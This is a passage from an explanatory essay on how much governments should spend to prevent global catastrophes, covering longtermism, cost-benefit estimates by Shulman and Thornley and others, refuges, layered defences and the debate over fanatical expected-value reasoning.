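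The drawback is that capacity in everyday use may not be free in an emergency. Very few of the factories that made childhood vaccines switched to Covid-19 vaccines, because children still needed protection from measles and polio. The same problem could affect standby factories that governments rent out. Glennerster and colleagues propose paying owners a yearly fee for the right to switch production, but a government may not want to use that right if the factory is making something essential. The world therefore needs some spare capacity that isn't needed for anything else in an emergency, and will have to pay more to keep it.

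## Should future generations or tiny chances of extinction decide the matter?

The calculations for vaccine factories and resilient foods counted only people who would be alive when disaster struck. Human extinction would also prevent later generations from being born. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Many longtermists think the loss of those generations matters far more than the deaths themselves.

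*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes a well-known version of the argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average. Using similar reasoning, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved.

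The argument depends on the assumptions that the future will probably contain a huge number of people, that their lives will be worth living, and that it is better for such people to exist than not. Many people reject the last assumption. They think we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people.

The answer also depends on whether we discount future lives. At 3% a year, Bostrom's 10^16 lives count for only about 330 million lives today. Longtermists reply that economists discount money mainly because people will be richer later, and that this is no reason to value later lives less.

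If we don't discount the value of future lives, almost no sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction is too large. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, and we value each at only $10,000. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in a million is then worth $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies

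Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that no democratic government could adopt a policy this demanding, and that none needs to. In their view, governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" considers catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the chance over the next century at 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

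They expect a ten-year American programme to cost less than $400 billion. It would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe over those ten years by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least 5 in 9 people, the programme would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost.

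Most of these inputs are cautious. The $7 million value of a statistical life is the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, and the calculation places all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

The exception is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Nobody has measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The programme would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is a cut of 0.5 points, which would return about eight times the cost but would mean removing more than a quarter of the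 entire risk.

Whether 0.06 points is a lot to expect depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

| Risks included | Ten-year risk | Share of it that $400bn must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war | 1.85% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics and nuclear war | 0.81% | 8% |
| Engineered pandemics only | 0.30% | 20% |

The second row matters because the AI estimates that Shulman and Thornley cite predate much of the recent progress in AI. Ord's is from 2020, and the other two are from 2021 and 2022. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the risk might be lower this decade than later because the critical period for AI could be more than ten years away. Faster progress weakens that reason for optimism, though it doesn't show how dangerous the new systems are. The third row matters because a nuclear war would probably kill 5 billion people only if it caused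 a nuclear winter, and scientists disagree about whether it would.

The total also hides large differences within the programme, just as the average return on the town's high wall hid the poor return on its extra height. At $646 billion for every 0.1 points, each part has its own break-even point:

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years | Cut in ten-year risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
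| Federal plan for biological threats | $176bn | 1 in 3,700 |
| Wastewater network | $122bn | 1 in 5,300 |
| AI safety and governance | $10bn | 1 in 65,000 |
| Measures against nuclear war | $10bn | 1 in 65,000 |
| Stronger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8bn | 1 in 800,000 |

These come to $320 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up generously. The cheap parts are much easier to justify than the wastewater network. A government that doubted the 0.1 points could start with the cheap parts and still expect a good return.

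### Passing the test on Covid-19 alone

Shulman and Thornley also offer another argument for readers who distrust forecasts of unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Such pandemics have come about once a century, so that reduction would prevent a fifth of them.

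The pandemic measures in the programme cost about $30 billion a year, so they only just pass. They would have to prevent at least 19% of such pandemics. The margin may be wider, because the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total has passed 1.2 million. It may be narrower if the country already has standby vaccine factories, since there would be less harm left for each measure to prevent. Still, the fallback replaces the least certain number in the main calculation with one that has some historical support, and any protection against worse pandemics would be an additional benefit.

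There is no similar fallback for AI, because there have been no such catastrophes to count. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade or so, well below the median of 5% or 10% in a survey of AI researchers published in 2024. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Valuing lives at $10 million each and ignoring future generations, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year. When he varies the inputs across 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. These shares of simulations depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not probabilities,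 just as the town's 14 successes in 24 combinations were not. His result does show that a rich country can justify spending very large sums on selfish grounds, provided that the money reduces the risk.

### Does longtermism demand too much?

Ord objected that longtermists don't have to demand extreme sacrifices. They can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may force on its citizens. Most people already think this way about foreigners, whose lives matter as much as anyone's but for whom few would accept unlimited taxes. There are also reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on the number of future people, such as a duty to past generations not to let humanity end with ours. Ord himself proposed only that the world spend at least 100 times as much as it does on these risks, and perhaps eventually 1% of its output.

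Shulman and Thornley answered that they were criticising the argument from the vast number of future lives. They accepted that other longtermist arguments avoid extreme demands, but said that those arguments don't establish how much risk a billion dollars of government spending must remove to be worthwhile. Cost-benefit analysis provides that threshold, which on their figures is about 0.00015 percentage points.

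Ord is right that longtermists can reject extreme sacrifice without contradicting themselves. But limiting spending to 1% of output is a political choice, like the minimum level of safety that Dutch law guarantees to everyone behind a dike. Such a limit can cap a budget, but it doesn't help us choose which projects to fund.

The two sides are also close in practice. Ord compared his target with the $400 billion programme, which he put at 2% of a year's American GDP. But that money would be spread over ten years, so it is about 0.2% a year. Shulman and Thornley think that a government which funded everything that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a longtermist government would, because the best measures would already be in place and would leave less risk for further measures to reduce.

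### Refuges

The two views differ on refuges, large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild. Suppose a refuge costs $1 billion and holds 1,000 people. If there is a 1.85% chance that a catastrophe will kill 5 in 9 people in the next ten years, the refuge saves about ten lives on average. At the current American figure of $14.2 million per life, that benefit is worth about $146 million, or 15 cents for every dollar spent.

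Suppose the refuge also lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a million. With 10^16 future lives at stake, it would save 10 billion of them on average, at 10 cents each. A longtermist would build it and many more refuges.

Shulman and Thornley propose settling this by finding out what citizens would pay. Cost-benefit analysis values a benefit by what people will pay for it, and people will pay something for causes that don't benefit them. The US Department of Justice has already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each pay $5 a year to protect the far future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Under this proposal, longtermists who want more spending should persuade their fellow citizens to pay more.

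This is a fair way to decide, though the amount may be hard to measure. In one survey, 23% of people thought extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Answers that change this much with the wording are a weak basis for a budget, even if they show that many people care once they think about it.

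The disagreement is smaller where people already live in the refuge. An isolated island country that stored food and learned to manage without imports would protect its whole population, so its preparations might also pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

### Three layers against extinction

A refuge is a last line of defence. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover if it does. An engineered virus could cause extinction only if someone released it, health services failed to contain it, and it then reached even remote islands and research stations or left too few people to recover. The chance of extinction is therefore

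*P*(catastrophe starts) × *P*(it becomes global, if it starts) × *P*(nobody recovers, if it becomes global)

If these chances are 10%, 10% and 1%, the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000. Halving any one of them halves the chance of extinction, so the 1% layer deserves as much attention as either 10% layer if halving it costs the same.

Extinction requires prevention, response and resilience all to fail, which usually favours dividing a budget among these three layers. Suppose that the first $10 billion spent on any layer halves its chance of failing, the next $10 billion removes a fifth of what remains, and the next a tenth. Spending $30 billion on a single layer then cuts the chance of extinction by 64%, while spending $10 billion on each cuts it by 87.5%. The shares needn't be equal. Nobody knows how to prevent a giant volcanic eruption, so money for that hazard should go to response and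 resilience.

A government that cares mainly about people alive today would divide the money differently. Suppose a global catastrophe kills 5 billion of 8 billion people, or all of them if resilience fails:

| Chance halved | New chance of extinction | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe starts | 1 in 20,000 | 25 million |
| It becomes global | 1 in 20,000 | 25 million |
| Nobody recovers | 1 in 20,000 | 150,000 |

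All three improvements are equally good at preventing extinction, but the first two save well over 100 times as many living people as the third, which improves resilience. If resilience meant a few thousand survivors in a refuge, the share of living people it saved would be close to zero. Strengthening every layer is therefore sound advice for someone who wants to prevent extinction, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis mostly supports prevention and response.

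### How long a future is at stake?

The case for the refuge depended on 10^16 future lives. Thorstad argues that longtermists who believe the risk of extinction is high can't also count on a future long enough for that many lives. If humanity survives one catastrophe, it still has to survive all the others. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires an average extinction risk of less than about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

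If the risk in every century is *r*, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries on average. With 10 billion people alive at a time, and each living for a century, the same $1 billion refuge looks like this:

| Risk of extinction per century | Average number of centuries to come | Future lives saved by a 1-in-a-million cut | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for 500 million years | 5 million | 50 billion | $0.02 |
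| 0.1% | 999 | 10 million | $100 |
| 1% | 99 | 990,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 40,000 | $25,000 |

For a given cut in extinction risk, the refuge is worth less in a more dangerous world, although campaigners usually stress the danger. If the risk is 20% a century, the refuge costs more per life saved than the best charities in poor countries.

Thorstad adds that the future population may be much smaller than 10 billion. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and one projection suggests that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue.

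His argument applies much less to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The benefit of saving people from the next catastrophe doesn't disappear because a different one might strike their descendants in 300 years. A $250 billion biosecurity programme that Thorstad re-examines shows the difference. In the most favourable of three models, the original estimate was at most $5 per year of life saved. After he allows for a 20% risk per century and assumes that the programme reduces risk only in this one, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. That is worse than his benchmark of $100 for charities, but a bargain by the standards of rich governments, which often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. (In the other two models it rises to at least $35,000, and in the worst case to $3.1 million.)

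A longtermist can reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives the next century or two, it may become wise enough, or spread out enough, to be almost safe. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis and doubts it, partly because every later generation would have to keep the risk extremely low. If one generation runs a 10% risk, it would take about 100,000 generations with no risk to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million.

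These doubts seem reasonable, but they still leave a vast expected number of future lives. If the hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being right and implies 10^16 future lives, the expected number is at least 10^14. The refuge is then again worth building at almost any price, even though there is a 99% chance that the future it was meant to protect won't happen.

### Should a tiny chance of an enormous gain decide?

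Someone might have to choose between a project that will certainly save 300 lives and one that has a 1 in a billion chance of saving a trillion lives but will otherwise achieve nothing. The second saves 1,000 lives on average, so the usual rule of maximising expected value favours it, even though it will almost certainly fail. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit.

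Most people find it absurd to prefer a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives to saving a few hundred for certain. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting this preference is worse. The argument starts with 300 lives saved for certain, followed by a series of trades. Each trade lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value, but success would save ten times as many lives. Every trade looks excellent, yet after about 2,060 of them the chance of success is 1 in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades along the way or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

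Wilkinson describes other problems with avoiding fanaticism. One way to avoid it is to let each extra life count for less as the total amount of good in the world rises. That total includes past good and so depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. An official choosing between two vaccines might therefore first need to find out about those people's lives. Other philosophers have challenged this argument, and Wilkinson defends it against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

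In 2021, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every theory must do at least one of three things: accept fanatical gambles, sometimes refuse a vastly larger prize because it is very slightly less likely, or allow that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. They found all three hard to believe and called the result a paradox. Someone who is sure that the final gamble in the argument from trades is a mistake can also conclude that one of the trades was a mistake, without being able to say which.

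Bradley Monton (2019) defended the simpler answer of ignoring probabilities below some threshold. The difficulty is deciding what the threshold applies to. Shulman and Thornley's programme amounts to 400,000 grants of $1 million, each lowering the risk by an average of 1 in 400 million. An official who ignored anything below 1 in 100 million would reject every grant if they were considered one at a time, but approve the whole programme. Applying the threshold to the whole programme avoids this, but then someone has to decide where one programme ends and the next begins.

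How much longtermism depends on fanaticism is partly a matter of arithmetic. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. $1 million pays for about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14. He meant this estimate to be far too pessimistic.

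If people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the average benefit is roughly

2 × 10^−14 × 6 billion / *r*

where *r* is now the yearly chance of an event that cancels the gain, such as a later extinction. The benefit exceeds 10,000 years of healthy life only if *r* is below about 1 in 83 million. If humanity instead spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, *r* need only be below about 1 in 7,400. Thorstad points out that settlers would probably stop to build up each planet before moving on, and calculates that *r* would then have to be below about 1 in 69,000.

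Nobody knows *r*, and averaging over the possibilities favours the longtermist grant. Tarsney finds that the grant is about 47 times better than public health even if there is only a one in a million chance of a future with both space settlement and an *r* of one in a million or less. But the chance that the grant saves such a future is then only about 2 in 10^20. On more optimistic assumptions, the case depends on probabilities of perhaps 1 in 100 million. Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up well for people who are willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but for others it may depend on how likely they think these futures are.

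Another, practical objection is that research on dangerous diseases can cause a leak that starts the kind of outbreak it was meant to prevent. If a grant has a 2 in 10^14 chance of preventing extinction and a 3 in 10^14 chance of causing it, the grant does harm on average, but nobody could tell from any evidence which chance is larger. Counting an enormous number of future people increases the possible harm as much as the possible good.

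A government can decide on the $400 billion programme without settling any of this if the programme really does lower the risk by 1 in 1,000. But it still has to ask how much the spending would lower the risk. At Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic rate, $400 billion would lower it by only 1 in 125 million, and Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion of benefits would shrink to about $5 million.
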